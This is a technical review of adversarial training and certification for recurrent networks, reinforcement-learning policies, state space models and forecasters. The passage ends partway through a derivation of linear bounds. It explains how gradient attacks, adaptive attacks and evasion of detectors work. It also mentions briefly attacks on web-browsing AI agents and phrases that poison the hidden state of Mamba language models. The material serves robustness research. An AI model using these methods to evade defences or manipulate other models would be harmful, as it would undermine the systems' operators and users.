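# Adversarial training for recurrent and sequential models compared with single-step robustness

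## Single-step robustness and what changes when errors carry forward

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm searches for small changes to the inputs that would cause mistakes, and the model then trains on the altered inputs. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label. In a sequential model, each step depends on earlier ones. A speech recogniser carries information from one moment of sound to the next. A robot's control network chooses an action, the robot moves, and the next camera image depends on where it moved. An early error can change everything that comes after it, so resistance to attack on single inputs (single-step robustness) may be a poor guide to how well a sequential model resists attack over a whole run.

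### Adversarial examples and the min-max recipe

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. A perturbation budget, ε, caps the size of the change. Most work on images measures size by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one coordinate. The usual budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. People rarely notice a change this small.

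In the standard "white-box" setting the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the model's loss $L$ with respect to the input, which is the direction of change that raises the error fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows that direction in small steps. As Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues set out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), it starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

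$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $\alpha$ the step size. Taking only the sign of the gradient moves every coordinate by the full $\alpha$, up or down. The projection then clips any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from the original. (Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss.)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the standard training recipe around this attack. They wrote the goal as a min-max problem over the model's weights $\theta$ and the perturbation $\delta$:

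$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current network, replaces the clean images with the perturbed ones, and updates the weights as usual. A ten-step attack adds about ten passes through the network to every update, so the method takes much more compute than ordinary training.

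A low loss under PGD does not guarantee that the network would resist every permitted change to those images, because the loss has many local peaks and PGD may miss the highest one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the peaks it reached were all of nearly the same height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their experiments searched around one fixed image at a time, whereas a sequence of fifty inputs gives the attacker a far larger space to search.

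### How robust the best image classifiers are

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. In 2017, a model trained with the PGD recipe classified 46% of the test images correctly under attack. The top model in RobustBench, the main public ranking, now reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models in that ranking with undefended ones, the best of which reaches 99.5% on clean CIFAR-10. The most robust classifier is therefore about six points less accurate on clean images than the best undefended model, and it still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images. In the same comparison on ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, with half the attack budget (4/255), the most robust model reaches 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% under attack, while the best undefended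 model reaches 91% on clean images.

Some of that loss in clean accuracy comes from comparing networks with different architectures. When Bunzel matched each CIFAR-10 model with an undefended network of the same or a closely related architecture, the average gap shrank from 12.0 points to 7.6.

Both records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which took adversarially trained networks and added operators that suppress small variations in their internal features. This raised the CIFAR-10 figure from 73.71%. The newest entry in the ranking dates from 2024, and a model presented at AAAI in 2025 arguably offers a better trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under attack. Much of the gain came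 from extra data. In a shorter run of a smaller model, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 57% with only CIFAR-10's own training images and 74% when nine-tenths of the training images came from an image generator.

A perfect score on this test is probably out of reach. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the source of the 73.71% model, fitted curves to how scores change with more data and computing power and found that the curves level off. People also misread many of the images that the model still got wrong, which suggests that the attack had sometimes changed what the picture showed.

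*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher robust accuracy, 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, for a randomised network with no adversarial training. The test used a variant of AutoAttack, the standard suite of four attacks behind the other figures, adapted to models whose output varies from run to run. Results from the two protocols are not directly comparable, and randomised defences have often fared badly under later scrutiny. About 75% accuracy under attack and 94 to 96% on clean inputs is therefore the safer baseline for comparison with sequential models.

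### Interval bounds through one layer

A failed attack proves little about robustness, since a better attack may exist. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, describe attacks as over-estimating robustness and verification as under-estimating it. Exact verification is NP-complete, so it does not scale to networks of ordinary size, and faster methods give bounds that are safe but loose.

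Interval bounds are the simplest of these. A typical layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wz + b)$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ a vector of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that each input $z_j$ lies within a radius $r_j$ of a centre $c_j$. Before the ReLU, output $i$ then has

$$\text{centre } \sum_j W_{ij}c_j + b_i, \qquad \text{radius } \sum_j |W_{ij}|\, r_j$$

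The absolute values appear because the attacker may push each input in whichever direction does the most damage. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so it only needs to be applied to the two ends of the interval. With weights 2 and −1, no constant, and inputs of 0.5 and 0.3 that may each be off by 0.1, the centre is 0.7, the radius is 0.3, and the output lies between 0.4 and 1.0. That interval is the input to the next layer. The prediction has a certificate if the correct label's lowest possible final score is higher than every other label's highest possible score.

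Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds because it treats every number as free to vary independently. If two units copy the same input, which may be off by up to 0.1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic allows it to be anywhere from -0.2 to 0.2. This slack builds up from layer to layer, and so also from one time step to the next in a recurrent network, which applies the same layer at every step.

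### Hidden states, decision processes and returns

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has read so far. In its basic form

$$h_t = \phi(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $h_{t-1}$ the previous hidden state, $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The network bases its output at time $t$ on $h_t$, and so on every input up to that point.

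The standard description of models that act is the Markov decision process. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy, usually a neural network, maps what the agent observes to an action. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

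The attacks that matter most for policies are observation perturbations. The attacker changes what the agent observes but not the environment's true state, so the policy picks its action from a false state $\tilde{s}_t$ and the environment then moves on from the true state $s_t$. The goal of robust training is to find the policy with the highest return when the attacker chooses the worst false observations. Later work formalized this problem as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The objective resembles the min-max objective for classifiers, with the loss on one input replaced by the return over a whole episode.

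### How far an error can travel

The effect of memory shows up in the smallest possible recurrent model, a single number updated by

$$h_t = w\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

Let an attacker add 0.1 to each of 50 inputs. The rule is linear, so the error in $h$ follows the same rule as $h$ itself, and after 50 steps it is

$$0.1\,(1 + w + w^2 + \dots + w^{49}) = 0.1 \cdot \frac{1-w^{50}}{1-w}$$

For $w = 0.9$ this comes to just under 1.0, and it stays below 1.0 however many steps follow. For $w = 1.1$ it is about 116. The budget and the error after one step are the same in both cases, so a single-step test would rate the two models as equally robust. Real networks have a matrix in place of $w$ and usually a squashing function that caps the growth, so 116 does not predict the error in any of them, but the distinction between errors that fade and errors that grow still applies.

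The effect of an error also depends on when it is added. With $w = 1.1$, the error added at the first step has grown to 10.7 by the end, while the one added at the last step is still 0.1, and the first ten steps account for 72 of the total error of 116. With $w = 0.9$, the last error is the largest and the first has nearly vanished. An attacker who could perturb only one step would therefore choose the first when $w = 1.1$ and the last when $w = 0.9$. The sign of each error matters too. If $w = -0.9$, adding 0.1 at every step leaves a final error of only 0.05, whereas alternating between plus and minus 0.1 produces the full 1.0.

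Errors can also carry forward in a policy that has no memory of its own, because its actions affect its later inputs. Misreading one photograph doesn't change which photograph a classifier receives next, but if a driving policy steers wrongly for a moment, the next camera frame comes from a different place on the road, perhaps one that never occurred in training. How much this matters depends on how strongly the environment preserves or amplifies the error, which is roughly the role of $w$ in the example.

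Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent recovers even when an attacker wipes out almost everything it observes. The same attack on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the agent trains. An attack with a fixed ε per step therefore does little harm in most places but is fatal in a few.

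This unevenness makes training harder. Naive adversarial training, the most direct transfer of the classifier recipe, collects a policy's experience while its observations are under attack. Training against a weak attack adds little, but if the attack is too strong, the agent never completes the task and has no reward to learn from. In a small grid world with attacks on the agent's movements, Schott and colleagues found that planning for the worst case produced an agent that avoided the path to the goal. They therefore scale the attack at each state so that a set fraction of the gap between the normal and worst-case returns remains achievable. With that fraction set to 0.3, the agent reached the goal.

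An attacker can also plan several steps ahead. An attack on a classifier aims for one wrong answer on one input, while an attack on a policy aims for a low return. Changing as many actions as possible is a crude way to lower the return, since many changed actions do no harm. Xu and colleagues describe an attack that uses a planning algorithm to find a sequence of actions leading the agent to a chosen bad state. The attacker then perturbs each observation so that the policy takes the planned action, and revises the plan after every step. A policy trained only against attacks on its current action is not prepared for this kind of attack.

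### Why the attacker must know the defence

A robustness figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, and researchers on image classifiers took years to absorb this. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces the history back to Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who showed that adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, could evade ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples.

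Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they spoiled the gradient that PGD needs without removing the adversarial examples. Some defences put a step with no usable derivative in front of the classifier. The attackers ran that step normally in the forward direction but computed the gradient using a smooth approximation, often one that returns the input unchanged. Other defences added randomness, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, close to what its inventors had reported.

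Researchers proposing defences responded by running their own adaptive tests, but these often missed attacks that worked. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen later defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and got past every one. Sometimes the original attack had stopped too early. For one defence built on an ensemble of networks, tripling the attack's step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running it for 250 iterations cut accuracy to 10%. Repeated runs and a second kind of attack reduced it to zero. Another defence, which blended each input with other images, had kept about 57% accuracy under the adaptive attack in its original paper. An attack that computed gradients through the blending reduced this to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

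Weak attacks are also a problem when used in training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training missed the examples that mattered.

Their conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks too strong. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack published defences on their own, and the best combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of an easier, exercise-style set. Models have improved considerably since then. Fixed test suites still cannot replace an attack designed for a specific defence. According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), AutoAttack badly overrates defences that add dummy labels to the classifier, because it counts pushing an input into a dummy label as a success even though this does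 not harm the defender.

Sequential models make such mistakes easier. Athalye and colleagues identified three kinds of obfuscated gradient, one of which arises when a computation repeatedly feeds its output back in as input, making the gradient vanish or explode. Recurrent networks have this feedback by design. In the linear example, the gradient of the final state with respect to the first input is $w^{49}$, about 0.006 for $w = 0.9$ and 107 for $w = 1.1$. A tiny gradient is accurate in that model, because the first input barely affects the final state. In a nonlinear network, the gradient may be tiny even when a harmful perturbation exists, so a gradient-based attack can miss it and make the model look robust when it is not.

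One of the thirteen defences did deal with a sequence. It protected a speech recogniser by transcribing the first part of a recording separately and checking that transcript against the start of the full one, on the assumption that adversarial audio would not stay consistent over time. Its designers had tried three adaptive attacks, one of which was almost right. Tramèr and colleagues suspected an error in that attack because it sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion, although enough added noise makes any recording unrecognisable. Their own version attacked the full recording and three different opening portions at once, and fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time. It needed a median distortion of 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels, compared with 41 for the undefended recogniser.

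The same thing still happens with AI agents that read web pages as images. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), compressing web-shop pages as JPEG files before the model processed them kept accuracy at 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression. Accuracy fell to 8.3% against an attacker who knew about it and computed gradients through it. When the defence was adding random noise to the pages, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The samples were small, but for both defences the uncertainty ranges for the two attackers do not overlap.

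## Adversarial training of recurrent classifiers, forecasters and state space models

Adversarial training needs an attack that can run on every batch. For a recurrent network, the attack must compute how a change to an early input affects an output many steps later.

### Gradients through time

The standard method is to unroll the network. A recurrent network that reads 50 inputs applies the same layer 50 times, so it is equivalent to an ordinary network 50 layers deep, with a new input entering at each layer. The attack runs the sequence forward, stores every hidden state, and then works backwards from the loss. For the final output $y_T$ and an earlier input $x_i$, the chain rule gives

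$$\frac{\partial y_T}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial y_T}{\partial h_T}\left(\prod_{t=i+1}^{T}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_i}$$

In the one-number model $h_t = w\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, the product is $w^{T-i}$. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every input, so PGD can adjust the whole sequence at once. This is backpropagation through time, the procedure used to train recurrent networks, except that the attacker changes the inputs instead of the weights.

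*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) gave an early demonstration of an attack on a recurrent classifier. The target was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps in memory. It classified film reviews as positive or negative. Because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, the attack replaced a word with the dictionary word closest to the direction of the gradient, and repeated this until the classification changed. It succeeded on all 2,000 training reviews, replacing about 9 of 71 words on average. The attack could use any of 10,000 words, even if the sentence no longer made sense.

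### Attackers who cannot see what comes next

An attacker who tampers with a live stream, such as a car's camera feed, has less freedom. Past inputs are fixed and future ones have not arrived. At time $t$ the attacker can choose only $\delta_t$, the change to the current input:

$$\delta_t = \arg\min_{\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon}\Big[\,\ell_t + \sum_{i=t+1}^{L} \ell_i\,\Big]$$

Here $\ell_i$ measures how far the model's output at step $i$ is from the output the attacker wants. The change to the current input affects every later term through the hidden state, but those terms also depend on inputs that have not arrived yet.

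The simplest response is for the attacker to act on the present state alone. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, treated the attacker as a feedback controller. They chose a function of the hidden state that shrinks as the network settles on the correct class, and pushed each input in the direction that made the function grow. The attack cut the accuracy of a recurrent network that read handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time from 96% to 61% with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (on pixel values from 0 to 1), and to 30% with a budget of 0.1. Their upper bound on the damage grows linearly with the network's sensitivity to its inputs but exponentially with its sensitivity to its own previous state, which again plays the role of $w$.

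Attackers do better still when they plan ahead. In *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022) trained a second recurrent network to predict the next few inputs. Their attacker plans changes to the current and predicted inputs together, applies only the current change, and plans again when the next input arrives. They compared it with a greedy attacker, who considers only the current output, and an impossible "clairvoyant" one, who knows the whole stream in advance. Averaged over their datasets at the largest budgets, the predictive attacker forced the desired output 98% as often as the clairvoyant one and 138% as often as the greedy one.

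When Joe and colleagues replaced the predicted inputs with random draws from past data, the attack kept 93% of its success. Most of its advantage over the greedy attacker therefore came from taking the hidden state into account rather than from accurate prediction. Looking too far ahead weakened the attack because the predictions became unreliable. For a defender, this means that live operation offers little protection, and a test in which the attacker sees the whole sequence is not unduly harsh.

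### An intrusion detector retrained against disguised traffic

Hartl, Bachl and colleagues made one of the earlier attempts to harden a recurrent classifier in *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019). They trained a three-layer LSTM, with 512 units per layer, to detect malicious network traffic. It processed one packet at a time and output a classification after each, using port numbers, protocol, packet length, the time since the previous packet, direction and protocol flags. The data came from two public datasets, CIC-IDS-2017 and UNSW-NB15, each with more than 2 million "flows" (exchanges of packets between two machines). The LSTM classified 99.7% of flows correctly on the first and 98.3% on the second.

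An intruder cannot alter packets as freely as pixels, since the malicious traffic still has to work. Hartl and colleagues let the attacker change only packet lengths and the gaps between packets. Packets could get longer but not shorter, and gaps could grow but not shrink. Except in botnet and backdoor traffic, where the intruder controls both ends, only packets sent by the intruder could change. Within these limits they used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises

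$$d(X, \tilde X) + \kappa \max\big(Z(\tilde X),\, -0.2\big)$$

where $X$ is the original flow, $\tilde X$ the disguised one, $d$ the sum of all absolute changes, and $Z$ the network's raw score for "malicious". The constant $\kappa$ sets how much evading detection counts against keeping the changes small. The floor of −0.2 makes the attack aim for a flow that looks harmless with 55% confidence, which leaves a margin for random network delays. About 80% of malicious flows could pass as harmless with acceptable changes.

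Hartl and colleagues set no fixed ε, so they measured robustness by how far the attacker had to alter a flow for the attack to succeed. Their score is the average distance for the easiest half of the flows, and is infinite if the attack fails on more than half. To make the network more robust, they added one adversarially altered copy of every malicious flow to the training data, labelled as malicious, and alternated between retraining the network and updating the copies. They updated each copy with ten steps of gradient descent for every ten passes of the network through the data.

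The required distance rose gradually during training. After a few passes, the attack could no longer disguise a significant number of flows for most types of intrusion. After 50 passes, accuracy on unmodified traffic was almost unchanged, which would be an unusually small loss for an image classifier.

However, Hartl and colleagues tested the hardened network only with the Carlini-Wagner attack that had produced its training data. The attack always starts from the original flow, so it tried each flow once, without random restarts. PGD had already done worse than Carlini-Wagner on the undefended network, and raising its budget barely helped, which may mean that gradients through the LSTM were a poor guide. The result shows that this attack stopped finding adversarial flows. Proving that none exist would require bounds that hold over every packet in a flow.

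Their other defence, removing packet length and timing from the inputs, is easier to trust because the permitted changes could then not affect the network. On CIC-IDS-2017 this lowered accuracy per flow from 99.7% to 99.3%. Accuracy per packet fell further, from 99.1% to 96.7%, mainly because length and timing help to identify an intrusion in its first few packets.

### What counts as a small change to a time series

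The intrusion study measured distance by comparing each packet with its own altered version. For many time series, point-by-point comparison is a poor measure of similarity, because deleting a spike, such as a heartbeat, can produce a smaller distance than recording it slightly early. For example, moving the spike in the signal (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) one step earlier gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which is a Euclidean distance of about 1.41 from the original. Removing the spike gives a flat line of zeros, which is only 1.0 away.

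Dynamic time warping avoids this by matching each point in one series to one or more points in the other, keeping the order, and choosing the match with the lowest total difference. The shifted spike is then at distance 0 and the flat line at distance 1. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, used a smooth relative of this measure as the budget for adversarial training. Instead of taking only the best match, it combines all possible matches $\pi$:

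$$D(x, x') = -\nu \log \sum_{\pi} \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_\pi(x,x')}{\nu}\right)$$

where $d_\pi$ is the total difference under match $\pi$. As $\nu$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary time warping. Because the measure is differentiable, the inner attack can follow its gradient, and Belkhouja and colleagues sampled 15% of the matches to keep the cost down. On sensor, heart and movement data, the resulting classifiers were as robust as or more robust than those trained with a Euclidean budget. The classifiers were convolutional, not recurrent. The tests used PGD, its one-step version and random noise, none of which looks for shifts in time, so they don't show how well the classifiers resist the changes that motivated the new measure.

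A forecaster's input is typically a sliding window, such as the last 96 values, so each value appears in up to 96 successive windows. An ordinary attack treats each window as a separate input, so it might raise the 3 p.m. reading by 5% in one window and lower it by 5% in the next, even though that reading has already been recorded by then.

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, require a single change $p_t$ for each timestamp $t$, shared by every window that contains it. They also limit it to 10% of the true value, $|p_t| \le 0.1\,|v_t|$. Their attack adds up the gradients for timestamp $t$ from all the windows that include it, and takes repeated steps with momentum. On data from electricity transformers, it raised the squared error of four forecasters by 10.9% on average, and that of the recurrent one, SegRNN, by 10.6%. PGD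 raised the error by 4.6% on average after Su and colleagues made its changes consistent by randomly picking one of the conflicting values for each timestamp. Because this repair is crude, the comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage.

The consistent attack still cannot run in real time, because the gradient for 3 p.m. depends on windows that end later and on forecast errors measured against values that have not yet occurred. A live attacker would have to combine the shared changes with the kind of predictions Joe and colleagues used.

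### Five state space models under attack

The most detailed evidence on adversarial training for recurrent architectures concerns deep state space models, which process long sequences faster than older recurrent networks. Each layer contains a linear recurrence,

$$x_k = \bar A\, x_{k-1} + \bar B\, u_k, \qquad y_k = \bar C\, x_k$$

with input $u_k$, hidden state $x_k$ and output $y_k$. This is the one-number example with a matrix $\bar A$ in place of $w$. Nonlinear functions sit between the recurrences.

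Qi, Luo and colleagues compared five designs in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (2024). S4 and DSS use fixed matrices and treat each input channel separately, and DSS also restricts $\bar A$ to a diagonal matrix. S5 processes all channels together. Mega adds attention, which lets a Transformer draw directly on any position in a sequence. Mamba calculates its step size and parts of its recurrence from the current input, so it can select what to store.

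Each model read a CIFAR-10 picture as a row of 1,024 pixels. The attacker saw the whole picture and had a budget of 0.031, almost exactly the 8/255 used for image classifiers. Qi and colleagues trained the models with PGD adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that trains on clean images and penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked versions. They tested with the ten-step PGD attack used in training and with AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the point in training where each model did best against PGD.

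| Model | Ordinary training: clean | PGD training: clean | PGD training: under PGD | PGD training: under AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | TRADES: under PGD | TRADES: under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 78.8 | 64.7 | 36.2 | 30.9 | 63.9 | 36.0 | 30.6 |
| DSS | 76.0 | 64.9 | 37.3 | 31.7 | 65.1 | 37.4 | 32.6 |
| S5 | 70.3 | 53.9 | 31.5 | 28.9 | 57.7 | 31.3 | 26.6 |
| Mega | 79.1 | 72.5 | 40.5 | 25.8 | 71.0 | 43.7 | 37.5 |
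| Mamba | 72.6 | 58.7 | 36.0 | 33.1 | 60.9 | 34.8 | 29.9 |

After ordinary training, every model scored below 1% under AutoAttack, so adversarial training clearly helps, though it lowers clean accuracy by 6.5 to 16.4 points. The best result, 37.5%, is still below the 46% that an image classifier reached in 2017. However, the models here were small four-layer networks that read images one pixel at a time, so the gap can't be attributed to recurrence alone.

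Qi and colleagues conclude that attention gives the best robustness and that Mamba's input-dependent recurrence does not help. The results with TRADES training fit the claim about attention, and Mamba's are unremarkable. With PGD training, the ranking depends on the attack. Mega comes first under PGD and last under AutoAttack, while Mamba rises from fourth to first.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the discrepancy is far larger. With the PGD recipe and a budget of 0.3, all five models scored about 99.9% under PGD and less than 1% under AutoAttack. S4 classified only 53% of clean digits correctly, far fewer than under PGD. PGD uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and the networks had probably learned to identify the label from the perturbation. Qi and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the digits contain so little information that the networks fit spurious features.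 TRADES mostly prevented this, and S4 and DSS kept about 89% under AutoAttack, but Mega still fell from 99% under PGD to 11% under AutoAttack. Testing only with PGD, the training attack, would have made all of these models look almost perfectly robust.

### Error bounds, attention and a cheaper substitute

To explain why the recurrences gain so little, Qi and colleagues derived bounds on the expected squared change in a layer's output. For a perturbation whose values have mean $\mu$ and mean square at most $M$, the change lies between

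$$c_1\mu^2\sum_{j=1}^{L}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{j-1}|\bar\lambda_i^{\min}|\Big](\bar C_j\bar B_j)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad c_2M\sum_{j=1}^{L}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{j-1}|\bar\lambda_i^{\max}|\Big](\bar C_j\bar B_j)^2$$

Here $L$ is the sequence length, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $\bar\lambda_i^{\min}$ and $\bar\lambda_i^{\max}$ are the eigenvalues of $\bar A_i$ with the smallest and largest absolute values. The products of eigenvalues correspond to the powers of $w$. With fixed matrices, the lower bound grows with $L$, and Qi and colleagues argue that adversarial training cannot get below it.

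That reading is too strong because the lower bound depends on the matrices, which training can change, although shrinking them may also discard useful information. If the eigenvalues are below 1 and the other terms stay constant, the sum levels off, as the error did for $w = 0.9$. If the attacker pushes values up as much as down, $\mu$ is zero and the lower bound is uninformative.

In Mamba, $\bar B = (\bar A - I)(\Delta A)^{-1}\Delta B$ goes to zero as the step size $\Delta$ approaches zero. Qi and colleagues warn that it could explode instead, because the formula contains the inverse of the vanishing matrix $\Delta A$, from which they infer that $\bar B$ becomes infinite. But $\bar A = \exp(\Delta A)$, so $\bar A - I$ vanishes at the same rate and cancels the growth of the inverse. Only careless numerical computation would make $\bar B$ blow up. With $A = -1$, $B = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$,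 its exact value is about 0.00995.

Their measurements are more persuasive than this derivation. They compared each model's internal features for clean and attacked images before and after every component. The difference between the two sets of features grew across the recurrence in all five models, and by more than fortyfold in Mamba trained with TRADES. This may be partly because a perturbation changes Mamba's matrices as well as the signal passing through them. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* that short phrases can overwrite much of the hidden state in these language models, and that adding attention layers protects them only partly.

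Attention narrowed the gap again, by more than 90% on training images but only about 60% on test images. Qi and colleagues attribute Mega's robust overfitting to this difference. In robust overfitting, a model keeps improving on attacked training images but not on attacked test images. With the PGD recipe, Mega's accuracy under PGD peaked at 40.5% after 39 of 180 epochs and ended at 30.7%. Over the same period, its accuracy under AutoAttack only fell from 25.8% to 25.3%, so the ten points it lost under PGD came from images that AutoAttack, the stronger attack, could already defeat.

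Qi and colleagues suspected that attention helps mainly by rescaling the recurrence's output, and that something simpler could do the same job. Their adaptive scaling module replaces each output $y_k$ with

$$\sigma(L_1 y_k)\odot y_k + \sigma(L_2 y_k)$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are learned linear maps, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $\sigma$ is a standard activation function. The first term scales the output and the second shifts it. Added to DSS and trained with TRADES, the ReLU version raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.1% to 69.4% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 32.6% to 37.6%. That nearly matches Mega's clean accuracy and equals its robustness.

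On CIFAR-10, the module improved accuracy under AutoAttack in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, activation function and training method (PGD or TRADES). The exception was DSS with ReLU and PGD training, which gained 3.4 points under PGD but lost 3.2 under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 gain is therefore not just an artefact of the training attack, but AutoAttack is a general-purpose suite, and an attack designed for the scaling module could still be more effective. On MNIST, where PGD training did poorly, the module did not help.

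### Forecasters with a detector on guard

Spacetime, a state space forecaster, encodes a window of past values and then uses its own predictions as inputs to forecast further ahead. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) simplified it to a linear map $H$ from past values to forecasts. In this simplified model, the largest singular value of $H$ is the most that a perturbation of total size 1 can change the forecasts.

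The entries of $H$ contain repeated powers of the model's matrices, so instability can make the error bound grow exponentially. The bound grows this way with the length of the past window if the encoder is unstable, meaning that its largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value, and with the forecasting horizon if the loop that feeds predictions back is unstable. In a small experiment on a noisy sine wave, the error under attack did rise with both lengths. But the encoder's largest eigenvalue was only 0.87 to 0.93 when Anand and Pappas lengthened the window, so that run doesn't show that an unstable encoder caused the growth.

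Their adversarial training replaces the usual ε limit with a detector that monitors the incoming data, and the attacker may make any change that doesn't trigger its alarm. This allows some attacks that a fixed ε would exclude, including ones that build up a large hidden state while the visible signals stay small. The attack follows the gradient until the next step would trigger the alarm. The forecaster then trains on the altered inputs with the correct future values as targets. The attack treats each window separately, so it doesn't meet Su and colleagues' consistency condition.

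When forecasting the hourly electricity demand of a single client, one of 321 in the dataset, Anand and Pappas report up to 10% less error under attack than a forecaster trained against PGD with an ordinary size limit. They divide the error by the size of the attack, which gives 0.35 for their forecaster and 0.39 for the PGD-trained one. They give no error under attack on these data for the original forecaster, without adversarial training.

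On three other datasets, adversarial training reduced the forecaster's average error under attack by 5% for San Francisco traffic, 16% for river flow and 3% for US births. Much of this came from better forecasting in general. On the river data, the error without any attack fell from 10.62 to 7.35, while the error under attack fell from 12.06 to 10.10. The attack added 1.44 to the error before adversarial training and 2.75 afterwards, so the retrained forecaster was more accurate but also more sensitive to the attack.

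Anand and Pappas tested the retrained forecasters only with the gradient attack used in training, which was sometimes very weak. With a detector that monitors the size of forecasting errors, the gradient attack raised the original forecaster's error on the births data only from 379.1 to 379.5. A second attack, which needs no access to the model, raised it to 922.4, but Anand and Pappas ran this attack only on forecasters without adversarial training. It scales all the inputs by the same factor, which scales the forecasts by about that factor because the forecaster is nearly linear. The attacker picks the largest factor that should keep the error below the alarm threshold, which requires knowing or guessing the true future values.

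## Certificates for recurrent networks: RNN-Guard and its successors

The most direct way to certify a recurrent network is to unroll it and apply a verifier built for ordinary networks. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz point out in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) that this multiplies the network's size by the length of the sequence, which can be hundreds of steps. They instead look for an invariant, a property of the hidden state that holds at every step, to replace the unrolled copies. Useful invariants are hard to find automatically, and their method does not handle gated networks such as LSTMs. Most verifiers therefore still unroll the network and try to keep the bounds tight from one step to the next.

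### Linear bounds carried back through time

Interval bounds keep only a range for each unit, so they lose track of what different units have in common. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, kept formulas instead. For the basic recurrent network $h_t = \phi(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$, their verifier first finds a range for each number entering $\phi$, and over that range it encloses the curve between two straight lines. The network's output $F$ is a weighted sum of the last hidden state. For an upper bound, the verifier replaces $\phi$ with the upper line wherever the weight is positive and with the lower line wherever it is negative. This gives a linear formula in $h_{T-1}$ and $x_T$. Repeating the substitution for each earlier hidden state leaves only inputs:

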